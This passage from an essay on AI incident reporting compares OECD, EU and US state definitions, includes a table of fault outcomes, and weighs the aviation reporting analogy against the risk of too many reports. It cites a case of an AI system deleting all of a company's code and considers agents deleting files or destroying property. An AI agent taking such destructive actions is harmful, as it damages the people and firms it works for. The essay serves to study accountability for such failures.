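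Agents have already caused losses of this kind, though not necessarily through sampling faults. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public, human-reviewed collection, noted a "pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents" in its report for February to April.

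The table applies the definitions to increasingly serious outcomes. The EU column is based only on the outcome, but the duty to report also depends on the type of system or model.

| Result of the fault | OECD incident? | Serious enough for the EU? | Critical in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user gets nonsense and tries again | Doubtful | No | No |
| Distracted driver breaks an arm | Yes | Only if the injury counts as serious | Only if the fault is a "loss of control" |
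| Distracted driver dies | Yes | Yes | Only if the fault is a "loss of control" |
| Agent's command fails with an error | No, but possibly a hazard | No | No |
| Agent deletes a small firm's files | Yes | Only if the loss is serious | No |
| Agent causes over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Yes | Only if the model's conduct is on the law's list |

The last row shows a gap in the state laws. A serving fault could destroy more than $1 billion of property without counting as a critical safety incident, because an accidental deletion is probably not a cyberattack or a theft, and a model that follows a garbled command has not clearly evaded anyone's control.

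### Should companies report minor faults?

The best argument for reporting minor faults is that a harmless failure can expose a weakness before it hurts someone. A bug that produces nonsense in a chat today might corrupt an agent's commands next month, and other companies may run the same serving software. Under current laws, those companies would learn about the bug only if the first company chose to publish a post-mortem or an outsider found it.

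Aviation has long collected reports of this kind. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for groups that include pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. They also cite a 2015 study by Dolbeer, which estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 per cent. Thousands of reports together can show which airports have a problem, even when a single bird strike may reveal little.

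The analogy has limits, because a fluent wrong answer is harder to recognise than a bird strike. Evidence of a chatbot fault is also split between users and the company, so it would make sense to collect reports from both.

Wei and Heim suggest that learning from mistakes and accountability may need separate systems, because fear of a fine can discourage honest reports. In California, for example, a detailed report could reveal that a large developer had broken its own published safety framework, a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

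Critics of broad reporting could reply that too many trivial reports would hide the serious ones. The OECD monitor listed about 13,664 incidents and hazards in late February 2026, and the same label can cover both a chatbot's gibberish and a fraud that uses faked videos of celebrities.

When serious cases are rare, even a good filter flags mostly minor ones. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, 10 of them serious, and its first check flags 95 per cent of the serious reports and 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 59 reports, of which about one in six is serious. If minor faults raise the total to 10,000 while the number of serious cases stays at 10, it will flag about 509, of which about one in 54 is serious. Staff who rarely find a serious case may start to skim the reports.

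This is a strong objection to putting every fault through the emergency channel, but a weaker one to a separate, voluntary channel for minor faults. Requiring one report per fault, rather than one per bad reply, would also limit the volume, since a single fault could produce thousands of bad replies. For Grok's gibberish, xAI could have filed a single page with the dates, the products affected, the number of bad replies, the component that failed and the repair.
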